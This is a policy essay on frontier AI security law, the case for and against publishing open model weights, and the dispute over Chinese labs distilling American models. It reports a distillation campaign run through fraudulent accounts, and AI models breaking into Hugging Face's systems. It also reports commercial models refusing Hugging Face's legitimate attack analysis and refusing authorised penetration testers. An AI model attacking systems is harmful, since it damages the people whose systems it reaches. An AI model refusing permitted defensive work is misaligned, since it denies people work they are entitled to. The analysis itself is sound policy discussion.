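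The FRONTIER Act has a smaller bias against newcomers. Companies that already qualify as large when it becomes law would have a year to comply, while a company that first qualified after that year would have 90 days. A newcomer can anticipate qualifying, so 90 days may be enough to write a framework, but it is a short time to find an auditor. Giving every company a full year would remove the disadvantage with little downside.

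amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter, accepts that the bill's classes protect small laboratories but expects trouble from the licensed assessors. If only a few organisations qualify, companies might wait months for an appointment, and a new firm could run out of money. The defence contractors' shortage of assessors makes this plausible. But only very large developers need a licensed assessor, and their duty starts no earlier than a year after the government licenses one with room for a client. A shortage would mostly trouble the incumbents at first. The risk for a rival comes later, when it reaches the top class and has 90 days to hire an assessor in a market where the incumbents already have contracts. The bill instructs the government's audit office to report every year on barriers to entry in that market, which would at least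 make a shortage visible.

The rules can cover a developer without shutting it out of the market. In the earlier worked example, the middle figure for security, $100 million a year, would take about 7 percent of the challenger's budget. A cost of $1 billion a year would be painful, but no current proposal clearly requires that level of protection.

The revenue test is hard to defend as a measure of danger, because a thief doesn't care whether a company has customers. The challenger's model, at 2×10^26 operations, could be about as capable as the leaders' models, and Nevo's point that the harm from theft falls on outsiders applies equally to it. A young company that is hiring quickly and has never had to satisfy a corporate customer's security department may even be easier to steal from. The exemption makes more sense as a decision to accept weaker security in order to protect competition.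 A legislator could instead cover the challenger and give it more time or public money.

The objection that security rules protect incumbents is strongest when the rules burden companies that spend over $1 billion a year on AI while earning little. Very few companies can do this, but they are the most likely to challenge the leading developers.

### Who can move the line?

Anthropic writes only that it "may make sense" to introduce the later capability test that worries Provos, and its proposal leaves open whether the money tests would stay. If they did, the small laboratory would remain exempt even with a dangerous model, because the rules cover only developers that meet both parts of the test. The rules would expand the way Provos fears only if the money tests were also dropped.

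California's legislators wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, though only the legislature can make them. The department has to consider whether a developer can tell before training if the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result.

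A capability test has several drawbacks as a way to decide which developers the rules cover. A company knows roughly how much computing power it will use and what it earned last year, but it learns what its model can do only after paying to train it. Testing for dangerous abilities costs money and requires experts, and a small laboratory would have to test its model just to find out whether it was exempt. Outsiders could not confirm the result without access to the model.

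The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the Under Secretary raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them, and would require the Under Secretary to consider an increase at least every two years. This would protect against the gradual widening that Provos predicts, because only Congress could extend the bill to smaller developers. But the bill would also require the Under Secretary to set the thresholds where they capture dangerous models, taking account of more efficient training. If a dangerous model could one day be trained with 10^25 operations, meeting that requirement would take a lower computing threshold, which the Under Secretary would have no power to set.

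Other rules adjust automatically. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill, covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices and earned their operator at least $500 million the year before, according to Broadband Breakfast. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so it takes a larger training run to reach the threshold. The EU's code exempts signatories from securing a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, on the sensible view that a thief would gain little from it. A small developer whose models trail the best open ones would benefit from that exemption whatever it spent on training.

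States could also change which developers are covered, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar them from placing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. For this ban, the bill defines a developer as almost anyone who builds a model, so states couldn't impose such duties even on companies too small for the federal framework. A simple duty to protect model weights isn't clearly on that list, though Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" under the plan.

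Trahan's November outline would reverse this. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the outline would keep more protective state laws and override weaker ones, and raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. A state could then presumably cover companies that Congress had exempted. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued at a December panel that inconsistent state requirements burden smaller businesses most. That is a fair concern for a challenger selling in every state, but the three frontier laws currently use similar cutoffs for coverage, which weakens the argument.

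### Regulating companies instead of models

Some of these difficulties come from trying to identify dangerous models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should instead cover large companies at the frontier, identified by a measure such as yearly spending on AI research. The number of operations used to train a model is a poor guide to its danger, because developers can improve the model after the main training run or let it compute for longer before it answers. Much of the risk also comes from what a company does across all its models, such as how it uses them internally and how well it guards its secrets. Governments already supervise large banks in a similar way, as institutions, and don't judge every loan separately.

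This reasoning applies better to security than to testing. A company keeps many models on one network, with one staff and one set of administrators, and an intruder who gets inside may reach them all. It would therefore make little sense to base security requirements on the number of operations used to train each model. Accountants can also easily check a spending test, and a company can predict a year ahead whether it will meet it. Most of the texts in the table already combine the two approaches, since they regulate large companies that have trained a large model.

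Their approach doesn't answer Provos's complaint about the challenger. A test based on spending alone would cover the challenger from the first year, as Anthropic's proposal does. Supporters of such a test could reply that a company spending over $1 billion a year on research is large enough that it should have to secure what it develops. That seems right for basic protections, such as those RAND places at SL2 and SL3. It is less convincing for the top levels, where a company with ten times the budget has a real advantage. For those levels, the FRONTIER Act's separate class of very large developers is a better model.

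The more serious objection is that a company test would miss a small firm with a dangerous model, which worries people who expect training to become much cheaper. But the case for guarding weights weakens as training gets cheaper, since stealing a model is attractive mainly when building one is expensive. If a small company could train a dangerous model for $20 million, a hostile state could train its own, and securing the small company's model would protect the public only from thieves who lacked the money or skill to train one. Those thieves might include criminals, so the gap matters. Security duties on every small developer would close only part of it and would impose the burden that Provos describes.

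## Does the case for guarding weights count against publishing them?

Open-weight models weaken the case for guarding closed ones, because stealing a model is less attractive when a comparable one is free to download. Open-source developers are more worried that the case for guarding closed models will be used against publishing open ones. If a model needs isolated networks and vetted staff to keep it from criminals, it seems reckless to let another company publish the weights of an equally capable one. Critics of lab security expect legislators to draw this conclusion.

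### From theft to publication

The argument has four steps:

1. Someone who stole the weights of a particular model could do serious harm with them.
2. The developer should therefore have to protect those weights, even if protection is expensive.
3. Publishing the weights would give them to everyone, including the people the developer is meant to keep out.
4. Publication would therefore allow at least as much harm as a theft, so anyone who demands strong protection for the model should oppose publishing it.

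Much of this is right. Theft and publication both end the developer's control over a copy, and after publication the loss is permanent, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A company can't reasonably claim that a model needs extreme protection and also that publishing it would do no harm.

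The harm that publishing weights could cause is not enough on its own to justify opposing publication, because many people benefit from it, while theft benefits only the thief. Users can run a published model privately, adapt it and rely on it without fearing that a provider will change it. AISI also uses open weights for some of its own safety research. So a legislator can consistently accept a risk from publication that would be unacceptable from theft.

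Suppose, to use invented figures, that a stolen copy of a model would cause $2 billion of harm, while publishing the model would cause $4 billion, because more people would misuse it, and bring $10 billion of benefits. If better security cut the yearly chance of theft by ten percentage points, it would be worth up to $200 million a year to the public, yet publishing would still be worthwhile. If both harms were ten times larger, security would be worth up to $2 billion a year, and publishing would do $40 billion of harm for the same $10 billion of benefits. The argument for security therefore counts against publishing very dangerous models but not moderately dangerous ones. Nobody can measure these amounts well, so people who accept this reasoning can still disagree about a given model.

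The argument also works in reverse. Developers have published capable models for years without a catastrophe, so someone could conclude that stolen weights wouldn't be very dangerous and that expensive security is a waste. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, grant that widespread catastrophic misuse of open models hasn't happened, but warn against treating this as evidence of safety because the models are improving quickly. Their warning seems right about future models, but it means the case against publishing those models rests on a forecast, as does the case for guarding them.

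### Where the argument stops

Most models can't do much harm in anyone's hands. In a post that Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The British law firm Mishcon de Reya suggests a rough line for hacking in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). It thinks the case for restriction becomes much stronger once models consistently outperform human experts at attacking computer systems.

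Current security laws do little to locate this line because they select developers mainly by size. A large developer has to plan how to protect every unpublished frontier model, including any that it could safely publish. A legal duty to guard a model is therefore no evidence that publishing it would be dangerous. If legislators overlook this, they could ban the publication of every model that companies must guard, which is the outcome open-source developers fear.

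Security also lets a developer choose whether and when to publish its weights, a choice it can't get back once they are stolen. This gives supporters of open models a reason to want good security too. When someone posted the first Llama weights on a message board in 2023, Meta lost control over who could use the model, although it went on to publish later versions by choice. A developer that publishes voluntarily can also choose which version to release, filter dangerous material out of the training data and warn other companies in advance, whereas a thief takes whatever is on the server. But security doesn't settle when to publish, and a company with a profitable closed model may never do so.

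Theft by a hostile state raises a different problem. Amodei worries mainly that authoritarian governments will get more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. He calls it "irrelevant" to this danger whether the models have open weights, and says the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret for its army and security services. A secret theft could give one government an advantage that others don't know about, whereas publication gives everyone the same model at once and lets defenders study it.

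This distinction helps less if the aim is to keep the United States ahead, because an American company that published its best model would be giving it to Beijing too. The distinction matters more for a model that is no better than what Chinese companies already have, since Beijing would gain little by stealing or downloading it.

### How far behind are the open models?

The marginal risk of a stolen or published model depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones, which researchers usually measure as a time lag. With a six-month lag, the best open models perform about as well as the best closed models did six months earlier. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, regularly estimates the lag and lists its results in *Open-weight models*. Its estimates of general ability use an index that combines many tests, while AISI's estimates cover only hacking.

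| Source and date | Ability | Estimated lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from those a technically minded beginner could do to those that need an expert. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI treats the network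 results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. The networks also had no active defenders.

These results compare success rates and costs, which Provos's experiments did not. On the tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. A criminal who needs only the capabilities of a few months ago can therefore get them for less than half the price of Opus 4.6, without stealing weights.

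The estimates are still rough. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, objects that both CAISI and Epoch test models in simple, standardised setups, without the programming tools that developers train them to use. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the jump in hacking ability it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. The Decoder reported that a joint test by AISI and CAISI found the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking but still far behind the leading American models.

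If open models stay about six months behind closed ones in hacking, stealing a new closed model would give a hacker about six months' advantage. Stealing it five months after its release would give about one month's advantage. After that, protection against copying would mostly serve the company's business, unless the model were unusually good at something open models can't do. A security rule that required the most expensive protection indefinitely would be hard to justify on these figures.

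The same reasoning makes it fairly safe to publish a model that is no better than existing open ones. It is less reassuring about the best open model, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If every developer compares its model only with the previous release, each step seems small while the total danger may grow large. A model six months behind a fast-moving frontier may also still be dangerous. In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature's findings include models "behind the frontier" among those that may one day pose catastrophic risk.

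AISI sees the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses in their own systems before anyone can get the same ability without safeguards. Stealing the closed model would shorten this time for the thief's targets, while publishing it would shorten it for everyone. This is a reason to guard a new model strictly even if the developer intends to publish it later.

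### What the rules say about published weights

California came closest to combining the two questions in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have required developers to protect these models against sophisticated hackers, prevent unsafe modifications, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Open-source developers objected that nobody can switch off copies on other people's computers, but the shutdown requirement covered only copies "controlled by a developer", not those downloaded by others. The duty to prevent unsafe modifications had a similar limit.

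The bill's release rule was the greater difficulty for open models. It would have barred developers from making a model available if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative of it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Derivatives included copies whose safeguards someone else had removed without further training. A closed developer could limit what customers did to its model, but an open developer would have had to predict what anyone who downloaded its model would do and take reasonable care against it.

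Under the bill, someone who spent more than $10 million on retraining the model, using at least 3×10^25 operations, would have become a developer with duties of their own. The bill was unclear about cheaper retraining. Read literally, it didn't count a copy retrained for less than $10 million as a derivative, even though a little retraining can remove safeguards. The original developer might still have been responsible, because the bill also covered harm that the developer's own model had "materially enabled".

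SB 1047 therefore combined a security rule with a release rule, so opponents of the release rule had good reason to oppose the whole bill. Later texts separate the two more clearly. California's SB 53 calls for cybersecurity practices to secure "unreleased model weights", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Developers must also publish a report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, but they don't need the state's permission to release it.

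The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, similarly limits its duty to "nonpublic model weights". Publishing the weights of an existing model could count as a "substantial modification" of it. If a company that had been selling access to a model decided to publish its weights, and the change called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, the company would have to publish a report on the model before or at the same time as the weights. This burden is modest and reasonable, since moving from a supervised service to a free download changes the risks more than most new features do. Much would depend on the criteria for a substantial modification, which the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write.

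The bill's duty to report incidents could cause open developers more trouble, because it covers unauthorised access to or modification of a frontier model's weights and isn't limited to nonpublic weights. If an open developer's licence forbade certain changes, a user who made them anyway might, on a literal reading, create an incident that the developer had to report within 72 hours. Adding the word "nonpublic" would solve this.

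The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out information that people can get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. Under that wording, a developer couldn't excuse its model's dangerous answers by showing that an open model gives the same ones. But the definition also includes the phrase "assistance that is not publicly available", which doesn't exclude help from other models, so a court might decide otherwise. Counting open models as part of what is available could let each new release justify the next, while ignoring them could make a developer answerable for a risk that would exist without its model.

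The EU's code of practice, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, supports the open developers' position on this point by exempting models weaker than a downloadable one from the duty to guard their weights. One company's decision to publish can therefore free another from that duty. But it isn't clear whether the developer of a model that is weaker in general but better at biology would be exempt. The exemption also removes the duty to protect against tampering, so it does nothing about the sabotage that worries Nevo.

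In SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and the EU code, a developer's duty to secure weights ends when it publishes them. This is strong evidence against the claim that security rules lead to restrictions on open models. The US government has since had a chance to go further and apparently chose not to, as its voluntary safety review for new models seems to leave out open-weight ones. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) objects to this omission. The proposals that alarmed open-source developers in July were to act against Chinese models over distillation, which is a separate dispute.

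### The July letter and Amodei's answer

Those proposals followed the release of Kimi K3, which came close to the leading American models at a much lower price. On 24 July a group of companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed a little later, and more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. Anthropic did not sign, and David Sacks was among those who accused it of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei responded in his post of 27 July.

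| Issue | The signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Economic benefits | Open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers control | Agrees, though he sees stronger competition "at least for some use cases" |
| Loss of control | Developers can't control released weights, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse | Agrees, and adds that guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply |
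| Safety research | Outsiders can find flaws and build safeguards, while closed models can fail unseen | Doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop |
| Attack and defence | Defenders need models comparable to those of attackers | Thinks it at least as likely that wide access helps attackers more |
| Distillation | A normal technique; targeted law should deal with unlawful extraction | Wants measures against industrial-scale distillation and says the letter's approach is the same |
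| Government action | No prohibition, and no "premature restrictions" | No ban, but mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models |

Neither side wants to ban open-weight models, and Amodei concedes that a ban on American companies using them would protect companies like his from competition. The two sides disagree about testing before release. The signatories want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", which suggests waiting until something has gone wrong. Amodei wants models tested for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release, with exemptions for less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. His position is stronger for biology, because waiting for demonstrated harm could mean waiting for an epidemic.

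A test worded the same for everyone can still have unequal effects. When a closed model fails, its developer can add filters, restrict some users and try again. The developer of an open model has fewer remedies, since anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the firm AE Studio on training methods that might make open models safer, but if such methods don't work well enough, some open models will never pass. He doesn't say in his post what should happen to them. Anthropic's framework suggests that an agency could bar deployment after a violation, so a test with real consequences might become a selective ban on open models.

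How harsh this would be depends on how the tester treats safeguards. It would make sense to test an open model with its safeguards stripped out, because that is how a criminal would use it. It would also make sense to test a closed model with its filters on, but only if nobody can steal the weights, because a thief could strip out its safeguards too. A closed developer that passes a test because of its filters should therefore have to prove to the public that its security is good. Open-source developers could insist on this, so that closed companies get more lenient testing only if they meet a strict security rule. The signatories come near this point when they note that attackers can breach closed models.

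The dispute about attack and defence is harder to settle. Amodei argues that someone with a good enough model might quickly weaponise a virus using widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The signatories' examples come from software, where defenders can find and repair flaws with the same tools that attackers use. Even there, wide access can favour attackers for a time. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. But Mozilla, which makes Firefox and signed the letter, could reduce this danger by shipping its fixes sooner. Nobody has a similarly quick remedy for a new virus, so the letter's case for defenders is much stronger for software than for biology.

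### The Hugging Face investigation

The signatories' best example had come eight days before the letter. Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's models broke into in July, needed to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The company first tried leading models through commercial services, but the services blocked its requests, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Analysing an attack means submitting the attacker's commands and malicious code, and the safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and did in hours what it says would usually take days.

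Fortune (2026), citing a later Hugging Face account, reported that Anthropic's Opus and Fable were the models that had refused much of the work. Hugging Face hosts open models and benefits from their popularity, so it is not a neutral source. But OpenAI, which had no reason to favor open models, confirmed that Hugging Face was already using them to contain and reconstruct the attack when the two companies made contact. Hugging Face also cautioned that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

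The episode supports the claim that defenders need models they can run themselves, but it gives less support to publishing the most capable ones. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models on AISI's tests and could still read the logs. A defender trying to find new flaws might need a stronger model, since that is probably harder than reading logs. Still, Hugging Face would have lost nothing if American developers had been required to keep their best models closed for half a year.

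Companies with closed models could also give verified defenders a less restricted version. The Record reports that OpenAI put Hugging Face into such a programme after the attack. This helps large, well-known companies more than a small one that discovers an intruder before it has applied for access. It also doesn't solve the problem of confidentiality. The attack data referred to captured credentials, and Hugging Face said a second benefit of running GLM-5.2 on its own machines was that none of this data left its systems. It advises other defenders to vet in advance a capable model that they can run on their own machines.

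Mishcon de Reya describes the same difficulty in ordinary security work. A commercial model may still refuse to help a tester who has written permission to attack a client's system, and the firm says that running open weights locally is currently the only reliable way to do some of this work. It would prefer tiered access, with fewer restrictions for professionals who accept accountability. That would help testers, but the provider would still decide who counted as a professional and could withdraw the service.

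### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues want to replace the choice between open and closed with tiers, in which developers open a model further as they demonstrate its safety. They point out that one company can decide that a model is too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after little evaluation. Common standards would address this inconsistency, but they would allow publication only with credible evidence that the developer can effectively mitigate the risks. That may be impossible for a capable model, because users can retrain it to remove the developer's safeguards, so a strict regulator could make the top tier unreachable. A more achievable standard would ask how much danger a model adds to existing open ones, but that baseline would rise as more dangerous open models were released.

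MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, would put open models through the same government review as closed ones and prohibit those that fail. He calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea". He responds to the objection that criminals would download a prohibited model anyway. Most people, he argues, get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and American law can reach both. Enforcement of this kind would probably stop ordinary companies from using a prohibited model, but it would be less effective against a determined group that already had a copy and its own hardware, as the Llama leak suggests. MacCarthy accepts that enforcement abroad would need international cooperation, especially with China.

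He also argues that open models shouldn't be exempt just because their safeguards are easy to remove, since people can remove the safeguards of closed models too, for example by fine-tuning them. This understates the difference, because a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can monitor customers and shut down the service, but it can do neither with a published model. His argument works better as a case for testing the unprotected model before release, when the developer can still decide not to release it.

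A regulator could also make release depend on time, letting developers publish a highly capable model once a comparable open model existed, or after defenders had had several months to use the new model through a controlled service. Such a rule would affect few developers now, since open models already trail the frontier by about that much. It would mainly restrict developers about to publish a model at or near the frontier, where the argument from theft is strongest.

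A delay would still harm competition. Closed companies could sell their newest models during the waiting period, while no open developer could lawfully take the lead. The strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3. An American rule couldn't make them wait, so it might slow only their American competitors.

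## Are measures against model copying and Chinese models about security or competition?

In 2026 most American pressure on Chinese open-weight models came from the accusation that their developers had built them by distilling American models. National security and commercial interest are harder to separate in this dispute than in the argument about guarding model weights.

### What a distiller gets

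A company that wants to distil a rival's model usually starts with its own model, already trained on a large body of text. It opens accounts with the rival's service and sends the rival's model, the "teacher", many prompts in the fields where it wants to improve. It records the answers and, where the service reveals them, the reasoning traces, which are the working a model writes out before answering. Then it trains its own model, the "student", to produce similar text from the same prompts. Developers routinely distil their own large models into small, cheap ones in this way.

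Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the whole model, including abilities that nobody has yet prompted it to use. A company that distils a model gets only examples of its behaviour, and can do this only with models that the developer offers to customers. The company still needs chips, engineers and a base model, and the examples don't reveal the original model's architecture or how the developer trained it.

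Distillation is cheap. Collecting 28.8 million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $2.9 million at the $50 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Fable 5, a small fraction of what it costs to train a frontier model.

How far distillation can take a model is disputed. In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but can't make them equal or better. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, writes in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* (2026) that a student model can outperform its teacher. This is possible because the student also learns from other training data, so Amodei's limit is probably too firm as a general rule. Lambert agrees that catching up costs less than inventing something new.

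### What the companies allege

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities on an "industrial scale". According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which broke its terms of service and its ban on use from certain regions. ARY News' *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of massive 'distillation' attack on Claude* (2026) reports that MiniMax accounted for 13 million exchanges, mostly about programming agents and the use of software tools, and Moonshot for over 3.4 million, which leaves very few for DeepSeek, the best-known of the three.

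Anthropic made the larger accusation in a 10 June letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. It said that accounts run by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models had held more than 28.8 million conversations with Claude (TechSpot, *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*). The campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company and said that distillation was helping China approach the abilities of Mythos Preview.

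These figures work out to about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A simple limit on each customer's use would therefore not have stopped the campaign. The case against Alibaba also therefore depends on evidence linking the accounts to each other and to the company, most of which only Anthropic can see.

No outside investigator appears to have published a check of either set of figures. Anthropic had an interest in them because it was asking for government help, but it also had a reason to keep quiet. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks how well a frontier company can defend its lead against China, which is an awkward question for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic is unlikely to have invented evidence that rivals can copy its product, so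 the figures are probably a fair account of what it detected. But a count of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved any Chinese model.

### Was Kimi K3 a copy?

Six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale, through a platform designed to avoid detection. He also said the company had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026), an essay critical of the government's response, recounts these claims.

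Moonshot denies distilling K3 from other models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls the government's allegation technically weak and quotes Lambert's view that, given the dates, Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". The dates do look tight, since Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 for all its customers after a 12 June Commerce Department order, according to Khawam, and K3 was on sale about five weeks after the order.

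Lambert thinks that copying from any closed American model contributed at most a small part of K3's performance. Moonshot credits changes in the model's architecture and training, which it says made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor. If that is accurate, the improvement can't have come from a rival's answers. Lawfare reports that Dean Ball, then a senior strategist at OpenAI, also thought distillation couldn't explain K3's performance, although his employer would have had more to gain from the opposite view. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, judged in *On Kimi K3* that the model was "somewhat distilled" and guessed that it was about six months behind the best closed models.

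None of these observers has seen Moonshot's training data, and the argument about dates rules out only copying from Fable 5. Moonshot could still have used older Claude models, as Anthropic alleged in February. Distillation probably helped somewhat, and Moonshot would probably have had a strong model without it. That is a poor basis for sanctions but a good enough reason for Anthropic to close the accounts.

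### The companies' case

The best security argument is that distillation weakens export controls on chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China so that Chinese developers can't train models as powerful as American ones. Amodei argues that distillation lets them build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow.

This argument holds even if no one steals a file and no private customer ever switches to a Chinese model. But its strength depends on how much distillation contributes. If Lambert is right about K3, stopping every fraudulent account would have delayed Moonshot only slightly, and the Nvidia servers in Thailand would have mattered more.

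Amodei doesn't extend this argument to a ban on Chinese models. He writes that a ban would shield companies like his without reducing the danger from misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It would not slow the Chinese military either. This is a concession, since without a ban Anthropic's customers might buy cheaper Chinese models. But he is vague about what should happen to distillers, asking only for "policy interventions to deter this behavior". Just Security reads this as an indirect way to eliminate Anthropic's main open competitors based on unproven accusations. Amodei's text doesn't go that far, but a government that wanted to exclude Chinese models could use his argument to do so.

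### The critics' case

According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, open-source advocates warn that treating distillation as theft could restrict open-weight models in practice, including independently built ones. For example, officials accused Moonshot of distillation before it had published K3's weights, and a developer in that position can't easily prove its innocence. Text written by AI models is all over the web, so a company that never opened a Claude account may still have trained on some of Claude's output, and its model may sound a little like Claude. A rule that let officials act on such a resemblance would threaten almost every new developer.

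Critics also object when these companies call distillation "theft". Leading AI developers trained their models on books, articles and code whose authors mostly never gave permission, and have argued in court that this was lawful. A company that takes this position has to explain why training a model on answers it sold to a customer is stealing. It can answer that the customer used false accounts and broke the terms of service it had agreed to. That would be a breach of contract and perhaps fraud, regardless of who owns the answers. Copyright would be an awkward basis for the claim of theft, since American copyright law generally doesn't protect text that has no human author.

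Another objection is that the companies can solve the problem themselves. Stout argues that the owner of a service can see new accounts, payments and patterns of questions long before any regulator could, and that protecting the owner from open competitors would weaken its incentive to repair its own defences. The market research firm IDC (2026) also thinks these companies' calls for regulation deserve scrutiny, because they could address the problem through their own systems.

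Anthropic's October 2026 measures, described in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), largely support this objection. Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which had been a way to draw out the model's reasoning, and kept older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. A new system looks for bulk extraction, and customers suspected of it face lower limits, bans, or charges for requests that return nothing useful. Anthropic says these measures cut the amount of reasoning text that could be extracted by 90 to 99 percent.

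The defences also have drawbacks. Anthropic mentions lost revenue, engineering work and possible disruption for legitimate users, and it reports a false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent for its detection system. If that rate applies per customer, a service with ten million customers could wrongly flag up to 10,000 of them. Anthropic also points out that a distiller will move to whichever American service has the weakest protection, and it has asked other providers and cloud companies to adopt similar defences. This is a fair reason for companies to cooperate, but it doesn't justify restricting the finished models.

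### What Washington can reach

In March 2025, OpenAI called DeepSeek state-controlled in its comments to the White House on a planned national AI strategy. It proposed that the United States and its closest allies ban Chinese-made models that violated users' privacy or created security risks, including theft of intellectual property. By the summer of 2026 its public tone was milder. A spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese open-weight models "are not an argument against openness", though OpenAI still warned about distillation.

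US officials also began to describe the copying as theft. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said his agency viewed Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, warned that open source was no excuse for taking American technology and said sanctions were "on the table". According to Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate*, Beijing vowed to retaliate.

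Interconnects quotes an Axios report that the Commerce Department had already considered, in 2025, putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which bars American firms from selling certain goods and technology to listed foreign organisations without a licence. The White House also considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. By mid-October 2026, according to Zhou, the government had done neither and had not restricted commercial use of the models.

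| Measure | What it would reach | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Sales of American goods and technology to a listed developer | Threatened in July 2026; no listing over distillation by mid-October |
| Emergency economic powers | Commercial transactions involving Chinese models | Floated in July |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Federal purchase and use of Chinese models, and of software built on them | Introduced on 1 October |
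| Senate defence bill, section 1651 | Defense Department use of models from ten named Chinese companies, and of models derived from them | A proposal in mid-October |
| Commerce rule on remote access | Advanced chips in data centres abroad that serve Chinese-owned companies | Issued on 16 November |

The Entity List would do little about a model that is free to download. As Stout explains, it restricts what Americans may sell to a listed company but doesn't stop them from downloading that company's model. American export rules also generally exclude freely published software. Emergency powers would be hard to use too, because the statute exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. The Atlantic Council raises practical questions about any ban, such as how it would treat an American company running a Chinese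 model on its own servers, or an American startup that had improved one.

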